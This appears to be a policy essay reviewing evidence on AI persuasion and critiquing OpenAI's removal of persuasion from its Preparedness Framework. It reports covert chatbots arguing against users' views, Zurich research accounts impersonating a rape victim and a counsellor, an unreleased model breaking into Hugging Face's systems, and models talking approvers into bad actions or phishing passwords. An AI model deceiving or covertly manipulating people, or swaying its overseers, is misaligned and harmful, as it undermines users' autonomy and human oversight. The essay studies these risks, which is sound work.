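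In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) judges that current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than the trials do, to include building relationships, directing mass attention and inventing ideologies. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world. The rating is an overall impression, and Linch is moderately uncertain about it.

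One field experiment in Linch's essay suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post replies on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI drew on for its test of rated arguments. Linch reports that the model reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users, compared with about the 78th in OpenAI's test. Its accounts also lied about who was writing, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. No ethics board would approve those tactics in a developer's trial, so trials may understate what an unscrupulous user could achieve. However, the forum's users had asked to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. The gap between the two percentiles is also hard to interpret because they come from different kinds of test.

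*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws the strongest conclusion, that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Much of the evidence comes from the midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted. Instead they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

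This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the AI-made advertisements were one-way messages and the trials suggest that conversation is more persuasive. The results also don't show that the advertisements failed, since Republicans might have lost by more without them. Polls are far too imprecise to detect an effect of the size calculated above. In a race with a million voters, 800 votes are 0.08 percentage points of the margin, and a polling error of four points is fifty times as large. The election results make an overwhelming effect unlikely, but they are consistent with a modest one.

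Tadepalli's evidence from campaign texts is better because a campaign can count replies directly. Tadepalli cites Parsi's response rate of 1.7%, close to the 2% in the calculation.

The most direct test of the sceptics' view appeared later in November. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. The third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

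Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

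In Kalla's experiment, the open conversation had a large effect, as in other trials, but the covert chatbot had little effect even though its users were already paying attention to it. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject arose, so its result reflects how often people raised the policy as well as how good the arguments were. A chatbot might have many more chances to argue about subjects that users discuss every day, such as their health or their marriage.

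The covert effect may also matter more than its size suggests. A shift of 1 percentage point among a million users is 10,000 people, 25 times as many as the texting campaign influenced, because nobody had to be persuaded to start a conversation. But the true effect could easily be zero. If Kalla's groups were equal in size, and prior attitudes predicted final ones as well as in the earlier illustration, an effect would have to be about twice as large for the experiment to detect it reliably.

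### Voters before real elections

The best evidence against the sceptics is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They tested chatbots that argued for leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Many people already had firm opinions about these candidates, whereas many persuasion trials use policies that participants have rarely thought about.

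According to CBS News, the US experiment had 2,306 participants, who rated their support for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and talked to a chatbot for a median of about six minutes. In conversations about policy, the chatbot arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her, and the one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. Vanguard reports that in Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing side shifted by up to 10 points. Rand, who worked on the study, says that about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in the other two countries, changed which candidate they said they would vote for.

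These results make it harder to argue that AI persuades people only about things they don't care about. They also fit Simon's claim that settled views are hard to shift, because the effect was smallest in the United States, where nearly everyone already had a view of Trump. However, the researchers recruited participants from online gig-work platforms and measured voting intentions, which Rand himself points out are not the same as votes.

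In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Rand says a conversation with a chatbot has perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. This compares one conversation with one viewing. If a campaign contacts 100 people and only two will talk to its chatbot, those two conversations have the same total effect as six to eight viewings. An advertisement that all 100 people watched would have more than twelve times that effect. The chatbot would match the advertisement only if at least a quarter of the 100 talked to it.

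Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that the effects would recur in real politics, but knowing may have made participants harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which disclosing a model's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A chatbot that hid its purpose might therefore be more persuasive in a single conversation than the chatbots in the election study.

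### A month with the same model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when someone returns to the same model every day, which a six-minute conversation can't show. In the trial, run with the UK AI Security Institute, 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The model came in five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers made these by adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, which gave finer control than written instructions would have. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and gradually disclosed more about themselves.

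At the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, and their sadness grew faster. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which includes acting on the model's advice. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

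The trial measured attachment, not how far a model could move people towards a chosen view. It is relevant to the earlier steps of reaching people and holding their attention, because a companion that users miss when they leave doesn't need to text strangers to find an audience. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. The 4% who did so every day were a larger share than the voters who replied to Parsi or Vector.

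A test of these models with only one session would have overstated how engaging people would find them a month later and missed people's growing attachment to them. Kalla's result suggests that long use alone doesn't make a chatbot persuasive. But Kalla studied a general chatbot, and people may respond differently to advice from a model they feel close to.

### What influence operations have achieved

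Covert influence operations seem a likely place to find AI persuasion at work, because their organisers have money, motive and few scruples. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

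These operations failed to find an audience, which supports Simon's point about attention. They are much weaker evidence of what a model can do once it has an audience, because the trials tested long conversations rather than posts and replies, and the operations in that report used models from 2024 or earlier.

A developer can also report only the operations it detects. Crude operations are probably easier to catch than skilful ones, so reported operations may be less effective on average than undetected ones. An organiser who runs an open model on private computers leaves no record with any developer. The reports are good evidence that some operations achieved little, but they can't show how many others exist or how well those work.

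Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found arguing against US export controls on Nvidia's chips. Tadepalli doubts the accounts changed anyone's mind, but offers no measurement. Counting fake accounts shows that someone is trying to persuade people, but not whether the attempt works.

### Whether the effect is absent or unseen

The lack of visible AI persuasion could mean either that the effects found in trials mostly don't occur outside them, or that they do occur but nobody can observe them.

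For campaign texts, the evidence better supports the first explanation, that AI persuasion has little effect because it reaches few people, even if it works on those it reaches. Campaigns know how many people replied, and conversations that never took place can't have had an undetected influence. The same is true of posts that nobody read.

The second explanation is more plausible for assistants that people already consult. Conversations with them are private, and users may not notice any influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. At each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when they later explained their choices.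 The researchers could detect the agent's influence because they had assigned its preferences at random, whereas interviews alone would have missed most of it.

Outsiders who study real products also see very little of what happens in them. To learn what ChatGPT told voters before the midterms, the Princeton researchers had to recruit 160 users in five states and have them install software that asked ChatGPT questions from their accounts. When ChatGPT had access to its memory of a user, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards that user's party. This slant might strengthen people's existing views, which a trial would miss if it counted only people who changed sides.

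The product can also change after release. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the team repeated its audit with 167 users about a week after the election. ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers about whom the user should have voted for, up from 2 of 576 before the election. Answers to 78% of questions seeking voting advice cited the voter-information service Democracy Works before the election, but none did in the second audit.

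Even two audits of the same product can produce very different results. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports a Yale study from October 2026 in which about 2,500 people put their own questions to chatbots. When users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations. The Princeton team's fixed questions included much less information about the user, typically a single priority such as the cost of childcare. A developer that tested only with fixed questions could conclude that its model almost never gives voting advice, even though it often does so when people ask their own questions.

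Neither audit measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group that used the same assistant without the slant, like the one Kalla had. Outsiders can build their own chatbot for this, but only the developer can vary the real product.

The two explanations have different consequences for testing before release. If persuasion has little effect because conversations are rare, a trial still measures what happens in the conversations that do occur. A developer would need to combine the trial's result with an estimate of how many people will have such conversations, and revise that estimate whenever the product changes. A new memory feature, a companion mode or a setting that lets the chatbot start conversations could multiply the number of people a model reaches without changing its trial scores. The developer should also consider the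 type of harm, since persuading 400 people to change their votes would rarely decide an election, but persuading 400 people to hand over their savings would be a serious fraud.

If the effects exist but nobody can see them, the absence of reported harm is poor evidence that a model is safe. Testing before release then becomes more valuable, because once a model is widely used, it is hard to find a comparable group of people it hasn't influenced. A trial would have to last longer than one session and compare what people do as well as what they say, since the specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment could not have reported most of the influence themselves.

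## The argument for dropping persuasion from severe-risk testing

OpenAI stopped classifying persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, before most of the large trials of AI persuasion had been published. The company based its argument on the kind of risk persuasion poses and cited no measurements of how persuasive its models were. Later evidence supports some parts of this argument and weakens others.

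### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, in December 2023. The company graded models from Low to Critical in four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The persuasion grade depended on what level of human persuasion a model could match. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model can produce as much as anyone wants at almost no cost.

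| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | Why OpenAI set the level there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a "low-quality article" | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Like "typical human-written content", or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Campaigns, marketers and scammers gain a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
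| Critical | Enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it was rated High or lower. By February 2025, OpenAI had rated several models Medium for persuasion in its system cards, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. None of these ratings blocked release or further development.

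The scale has a wide gap between Medium and High. Researchers can recruit randomly chosen people as a baseline for Medium, but they can't hire a country-wide change agent, the baseline for High. OpenAI didn't define that term, and it called its thresholds speculative. If the term means someone like the leader of a mass movement, much of that person's influence comes from reputation and followers, which a conversation with a stranger doesn't measure. The models that beat champion debaters in the 2026 trials were clearly above Medium in typed conversation, but nobody can say whether they had reached High. They were a long way from Critical, which requires persuading "almost anyone". About half of the participants who began opposed to a policy supported it afterwards, and they only had to move a slider.

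Removing the persuasion category affected tests of deception and *social engineering* (tricking people into giving away information or access) as well as tests of political opinion.

### What changed in April 2025

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI explains in one paragraph why it removed persuasion. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It cites its own work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where media come from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Finally, it writes that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that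 persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

According to the change log, OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels from every category because they had played no practical part in its work. It added a second tier, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to this tier but removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

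Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing its models for persuasion before release. The framework is less definite. In it, OpenAI wrote that it would handle the risk elsewhere and keep studying persuasive capabilities, but didn't promise to study them before each release.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began the rewrite mentioned earlier because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes, none of which concerns persuasion. They include stricter isolation of research computers, wider monitoring, and a requirement for stronger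 evidence that models behave as intended during training.

OpenAI developed the same themes in later posts. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described an unfinished framework that would require structured safety documentation for training runs. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to public release.

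In 2025, OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level. When it declared on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, it still cited the 2025 version. A company can therefore miss its own timetable for revising a framework even in a category it tracks closely.

### The argument in steps

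OpenAI's paragraph is short, but its reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.
2. Persuasion doesn't create a risk that meets all five criteria.
3. Usage rules, monitoring for misuse and wider social measures can deal with the risks that persuasion does create.
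4. Persuasion therefore doesn't need a place in the framework.

The first two steps are enough to show that persuasion shouldn't be a tracked category. The third responds to the worry that nobody will deal with the risk once the category is dropped, and it has the least support in the text. Records of where media come from may help people recognise a faked video, but they do little for someone who already knows she is talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing.

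CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. The new version tells models to help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI said that its current models didn't yet fully reflect it. Without a test, nobody knows how far a model falls short of such a rule.

The second step depends on which criterion persuasion fails, and OpenAI doesn't say. When it rules persuasion out, it refers to the definition of severe harm and then to "the criteria" in general, so severity is the only criterion it clearly relies on. OpenAI was more specific about AI self-improvement, which it made a separate tracked category because the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable.

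Others have suggested different grounds for the exclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the removal partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. If persuasion was excluded because its harms aren't severe enough, it might return once models can do more damage, but if testing is the obstacle, OpenAI would need better tests first.

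A single scenario has to meet all five criteria, so a critic can't show that persuasion qualifies by pointing to small scams, which are plausible, and then to a superhuman persuader, which would be severe.

### Whether the harm is severe

Fraud shows how hard it is for persuasion to reach OpenAI's bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Scammers who used a chatbot to take $20,000 from each victim would need 10 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses. If 2% of the people they contacted talked to the chatbot, as in the earlier campaign example, and 5% of those paid, the scammers would have to contact 10 billion people, more than the world's population.

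The result is different for an assistant that people already use. Suppose an assistant with 300 million users covertly argued against a vaccine, and this led 1% of them to refuse it. If refusing raised each person's risk of death by one in a thousand, 3,000 people would die. Kalla found that eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion on economic policy by one percentage point, though the true effect could have been zero. Changing what people do about their health might be harder. Few outsiders could cause this harm, because they don't control the assistant. It would take the developer, someone who had tampered with the model, or a model that pursued the goal by itself.

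The definition also leaves unclear whether many small harms can add up to a severe one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI appears to count them together, since one danger it lists for the High level is that automation could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks. If it counted scams the same way, an increase in scams could qualify even though no single scam would, but only if the increase were very large.

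In 2023, OpenAI cited the danger to elections to justify the High level, but under its 2025 definition, a manipulated election is a severe harm only if it leads to deaths or huge economic losses. OpenAI says the high bar helps it give the worst risks the attention they deserve. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't show that losing a fair election matters less than losing a few hundred billion dollars. Someone who thinks the two are comparable will reject the definition, and persuasion trials can't resolve that disagreement.

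The severity argument is therefore a good reason to exclude the kinds of persuasion outsiders have attempted so far, such as texting voters or running fake accounts, but a weaker reason to ignore what a widely used assistant could do to the people who rely on it.

### Plausible and measurable

A risk is plausible in OpenAI's sense if someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. This standard is easy to meet, and OpenAI's own 2023 framework seems to meet it by stating that a superhuman persuader could extract secrets or control nation-states. The strongest counterargument is that naming an outcome doesn't show how the capability would lead to it, and the field evidence suggests that most attempts fail because they never find an audience. The causal path is clearer in the vaccine example because the assistant already has an audience.

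A risk counts as measurable only if there are tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Randomised trials measure changes in opinion well, but they leave out how many people a model will reach, and researchers can't ethically test whether it could talk someone out of life-saving treatment. Simulated targets avoid the ethical problem, but the rankings they produce barely agree with one another.

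Biological risk, like persuasion, has to be tested indirectly. OpenAI measures how well a model supplies the critical information for each of five stages of making a biological weapon. These tests are informative because an attacker who fails at any stage can't make the weapon. Persuasion also happens in steps, from first contact to action, but the step that most often fails is getting people's attention, which depends more on the product and its users than on the model. A poor score on a biological test is therefore better evidence of safety than a poor score on a persuasion test.

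The anonymous researcher also called persuasion more ambivalent than the risks of weapons or hacking. A model that can talk people into believing conspiracy theories can also talk them out of it, so a high score isn't bad in itself. But OpenAI says much the same about the categories it kept, since skill in biology or cybersecurity can serve defence and discovery as well as attack. A better argument is that a working weapon is dangerous whoever designed it, whereas a change of mind may be good or bad, and people often disagree about which.

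### Net new

A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the outcome with the tools available in about 2021. An obvious reason to say that persuasion fails this test is that demagogues, fraudsters and propagandists caused enormous harm long before language models existed. The 2023 High level for persuasion also used a human as its standard, so it described something people could already do.

However, OpenAI adds that an outcome can be new because of its scale, its cost or who achieves it. In 2021, one person couldn't hold a million personal conversations in a week. Based on the estimate Simon cites, the cost advantage looks smaller once a campaign pays to reach people. The change in who can persuade effectively is larger, because a lone activist or a small criminal group can now use an AI that outperforms professional persuaders in text conversations.

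Whether persuasion meets the novelty criterion depends on how precisely someone describes the outcome. "Voters believe false claims" isn't new, but "a group of three people holds tailored conversations with every undecided voter in a country" would be. Almost any outcome counts as new if described in enough detail, so the criterion is useful only if the details that make an outcome new also make it more harmful.

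A comparison with the fixed date of 2021 also includes the whole increase over several releases, while Google's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor misses any increase from earlier releases.

### Instantaneous or irremediable

The last criterion requires that people feel the severe harm immediately, or that no feasible measure could remedy it afterward. It came partly from Meta's safety framework. Zvi dislikes the requirement but grants its purpose, because there is less reason to hold back a model if society can notice a harm and deal with it after it begins.

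The evidence on attitudes supports OpenAI's position, since much of the change in opinion fades within a month and corrections can reverse it. A company can also withdraw a model or block an account once it discovers misuse.

But the criterion concerns harm, which can remain after people correct their beliefs. A voter who regrets her choice after an election can't take back her vote. A man who realises that an investment was a fraud has still lost his savings, and someone who changes his mind about a vaccine after falling ill may be too late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, argues that small-scale misuse of models for hacking or biology would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse. Such early discovery is also less likely with persuasion, because the people affected may not know that a model influenced them.

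This criterion can therefore exclude campaigns that only leave people with a mistaken opinion, but not every case in which people act on that opinion. Severity still matters in those cases because most irreversible acts harm one person at a time.

### Persuasion that people would not want to undo

Zvi objects that OpenAI considers only mundane and reversible kinds of persuasion. Society can correct a false rumour if enough people want to, but a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that there is nothing to correct, and could persuade the people who might otherwise have stopped it. He thinks a model at the Critical level could even convince people that it wasn't at that level. He also thinks this problem would begin well before models reached the Critical level, and that society would have no way to deal with a model that reached it.

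A harm may be irremediable because people no longer want a remedy. OpenAI's wording arguably covers this case, since a remedy that nobody will use isn't feasible. If so, extreme persuasion meets the last criterion, and it would probably also meet the tests of severity and novelty. The remaining grounds for excluding it are plausibility and measurement.

There is little sign that current models are close to being able to make almost anyone act against their own interests. The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that models persuade by supplying a lot of information quickly, which is a different ability. But the trials didn't include a model that could also contact a person's friends and coworkers.

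Testers could also protect themselves against some of what Zvi fears by running a randomised trial, which doesn't require them to talk to the model or rely on what it says about itself. The executives who act on the result are harder to protect if they use the same model for advice every day.

OpenAI could also reply that it will restore persuasion if evidence of extreme ability appears, since it calls the framework a living document. Zvi thinks that would be too late. He regrets that version 2 also dropped the 2023 commitment to look for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had identified. ailabwatch welcomes that change, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. But OpenAI had already described the danger from persuasion, so it could keep looking for it without a category for unknown dangers.

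### Moving the risk to another level of policy

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI appeared to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a question for society and regulators, or deal with it through its rules on how people develop and use its models. OpenAI's text supports both readings. If Krishna is right, the company still accepts that persuasion is a risk and has only changed who handles it and how.

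The new arrangement may handle ordinary harms better. A severe-risk threshold is poorly suited to dealing with a misleading advertisement or a fake account, while a team that investigates misuse can act within days. But these policies don't specify a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must do more. If the next model were twice as persuasive, the rule against political manipulation would be the same, and OpenAI's managers would decide whether to add safeguards.

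Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignores context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Her point also applies to persuasion trials, which mostly recruit paid adult volunteers and report averages. A model that moves the average participant by two points might move a lonely teenager by ten. OpenAI can reply that its other policies should handle harm to particular groups when that harm falls below the severe threshold. That reply is adequate only if those policies include testing the model on questions that matter to those groups.

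Others questioned the motive. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a "troubling trend" if companies gave less priority to risks just as their models approached them. The timing can't establish a motive. Version 2 lets OpenAI release a model at the High level once it has adequate safeguards. With persuasion still on the list, OpenAI could still have released a highly persuasive model, but it would have had to decide what counted as an adequate safeguard against persuasion and defend that decision, which even a well-intentioned company may have wanted to avoid.

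ailabwatch agrees with dropping persuasion, even though it calls version 2 "totally inadequate", especially on models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Its writer is somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but less worried about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. This position is more precise than OpenAI's because it separates the part of the old category that could safely be dropped from the part that still needed attention.

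### Measuring before the threshold is near

Zvi also argues that a developer has to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. A single measurement shows how persuasive a model is but not how quickly models are improving. Suppose a conversation with today's model moves people by 13 points, and a developer would be alarmed at 20. If each year's models add two points, the developer has three and a half years to prepare, but if they add four, it has less than two years. Testing two models in the same trial would give a first estimate of the rate.

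Version 2 makes such trends harder to see in every category. It drops the Low and Medium levels, so a model that has just begun to help with a dangerous task and one that can barely attempt it both count only as below High. Zvi concedes that the lower levels had no practical effect on releases, but he found them useful for comparing models. ailabwatch adds that the 2023 framework was better on forecasting because it suggested that OpenAI would predict when a model would cross a threshold and prepare in advance.

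In an April 2026 update to its framework announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, alongside its Critical Capability Levels.

OpenAI has a good reply to part of this objection. Developers can store old models and test them later, so a pause in testing doesn't have to leave a permanent gap in the record. A single trial of models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 would be better evidence than three separate trials. OpenAI could also leave much of the early measurement to academics, who have done most of the large trials.

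Neither option gives a warning before release. A later trial can show that a model was unusually persuasive only after millions of people have used it. Academics normally get access at about the same time as the public, and they usually can't test a version without safety training. These delays may be acceptable if a sudden jump in persuasiveness is unlikely, but the gain between two versions of GPT-4o, described earlier, is a reason for some caution.

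A company that measures risks early must also choose which ones to measure. Almost any skill might become dangerous if it improved enough, and a company that tracked them all could give each very little attention. Persuasion has a stronger case for being tracked than most skills because OpenAI had already worked out how it could become catastrophic and built tests for it.

### Persuasion inside other risks

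A model may never change an election and still use persuasion to cause a severe harm of another kind. In cybersecurity, for instance, the easiest way into a network may be to talk an employee into giving away a password. Suppose a model breaks into a company's network in 10% of attempts without a password and in 60% with one. If it can get a password from an employee one time in five, its overall success rate is:

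0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

The model's success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, although its technical skill is the same. A developer that tested only technical skill would report 10% and might conclude that the model was below the High threshold. The percentages are invented, but such a test understates the success rate whenever persuasion removes the hardest technical step.

OpenAI recognises this connection in version 2. One of its Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy, covers a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, including successful social engineering "when needed". Another, Undermining Safeguards, covers deceiving people or colluding with other models to get round the restrictions on a model. OpenAI removed the category that had contained its deception tests but kept deception as a research topic where it threatens the company's own controls,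 so Etzioni was only partly right when he told Goldman and Kahn that "downgrading deception" was a mistake.

Persuasion could also make a tracked risk worse by weakening human oversight. OpenAI lists requiring a person to approve a model's actions as a possible safeguard against misbehaviour. This offers little protection if the model can talk the person into approving. The specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment usually chose the option their AI agent favoured. All the options were defensible, so the result doesn't show that they would have approved a harmful one. But it suggests that experts can follow a model's preference without noticing, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on their independent judgement.

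Good procedures can reduce this danger. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in 2026, automated investigators examine a model's actions and the reasoning it gave. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This makes a clever excuse from the model less useful, because any remaining doubt is a reason to pause. A persuasive model would have a much better chance of avoiding intervention if staff had to prove wrongdoing first.

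OpenAI could fairly answer that none of this calls for a separate persuasion category. It can include phishing in its cyberattack tests, and it can test for threats to oversight by checking whether a model talks reviewers into approving bad actions. Such tests would probably be more informative than a general persuasion score. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that a model's rank on one manipulation task was a poor predictor of its rank on another, so success at changing opinions on pensions may not predict success at stealing passwords. But if OpenAI gives this answer, it has to run the specific tests and include people as targets when it assesses how dangerous a model is.

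### No threshold, or no measurement

The five criteria determine which capabilities OpenAI tracks most closely. OpenAI may still have reason to measure a capability that fails them, and the framework has a second tier, called Research Categories, for such capabilities. A capability can qualify if it needs more study before anyone can measure it rigorously, or if it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. For these categories, OpenAI commits to developing its account of the threat, improving the tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible.

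Persuasion seems to fit both descriptions. If it is hard to test before release, as the anonymous researcher argues, that is a reason to develop better tests. Its role in social engineering and oversight is a reason to watch it even if changes in political opinion never cause severe harm. OpenAI took this approach to nuclear weapons, which it couldn't study fully without classified information. It moved them to the second tier and kept working on the problem. Zvi accepted that change but objected that persuasion hadn't even become a Research Category.

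OpenAI would need a stronger premise than the one it gives to justify leaving persuasion out of both tiers. The second tier covers capabilities with the potential to "cause or contribute to severe harm", so the company would have to show either that persuasion can't contribute to such harm or that its other work already covers the ways it could. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a framework that names social engineering and deception as research topics. The second is more credible. OpenAI could say that it divided the old category sensibly, keeping the parts that matter for cyberattacks and oversight and leaving political persuasion to its usage policies.

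That defence leaves out the influence an assistant has on the people who use it every day. Such influence isn't an outside attack or an attempt to escape oversight, and it need not be political. The defence also depends on OpenAI testing the parts it kept. The framework provides for testing every tracked category before any release it covers and publishing the results. For Research Categories it provides only for periodic reviews, and ailabwatch notes that it isn't clear when, or whether, OpenAI will measure those capabilities.

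## What testing costs and what could replace it

The burden of testing is a plausible reason to stop, because a large trial takes months and usually involves misleading the participants, though OpenAI didn't mention this when it removed persuasion from its framework. When it announced the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep up. To keep pace, it relies on automated tests, with expert-led "deep dives" to check that they measure the right things.

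### Money and time

Participants are fairly cheap. Suppose a developer pays £4 a person for about 20 minutes of their time and the recruitment website's fee. Under the assumptions in the section on randomised trials, showing that a model persuades people at all would cost less than £400, but detecting a one-point difference between two models would cost about £28,000. At the same rate, the 76,977 participants in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues would have cost about £308,000.

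Expert persuaders cost far more than the people they talk to. In the 2026 trials, professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and held 975 conversations. If each conversation lasted 14 minutes, the median in those trials, the canvassers' talking time alone cost about £32,000. The people they talked to would have cost less than £4,000 at £4 each. A developer can avoid the expense of expert persuaders by comparing its new model with an old one instead.

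The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Twelve researchers wrote Google DeepMind's manipulation study, and if each spent two months on it, the study took two years of skilled work. A second study should take much less. Akbulut and colleagues used Deliberate Lab, a platform for online experiments whose code is public. A developer could reuse the platform and their published materials to test another model.

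A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford all of this, so delay is a bigger obstacle than cost. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that large studies with people can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists five OpenAI and Google DeepMind models with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026. A developer that repeated a full study too often could halt its own releases.

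Google met its deadline for Gemini 3 Pro with a trial of 610 people, which was too few for a precise comparison with the previous model. It published its study of 10,101 people four months later.

### What researchers may do to participants

Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies under an internal Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics. Researchers can't ethically cause real harm, so they can't directly test whether a model could persuade someone to give away their savings or stop taking their medication.

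Participants also can't give fully informed consent if researchers hide the model's goal. Someone who signs a form saying they may talk to an AI hasn't knowingly agreed to a covert attempt to change their mind. Ethics boards often accept some deception if the risk is small, the study couldn't work without it and the researchers debrief participants afterwards. Debriefing is probably better at correcting false beliefs than at undoing feelings. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, corrections reversed the rise in conspiracy beliefs, but a short debriefing video is unlikely to stop someone missing an AI companion they have talked to for a month.

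Researchers reduce the remaining risk by choosing their topics carefully. They ask participants about pensions or high-speed rail, or invent a food supplement so that nobody can buy it. They test arguments for murder or trafficking on simulated users instead.

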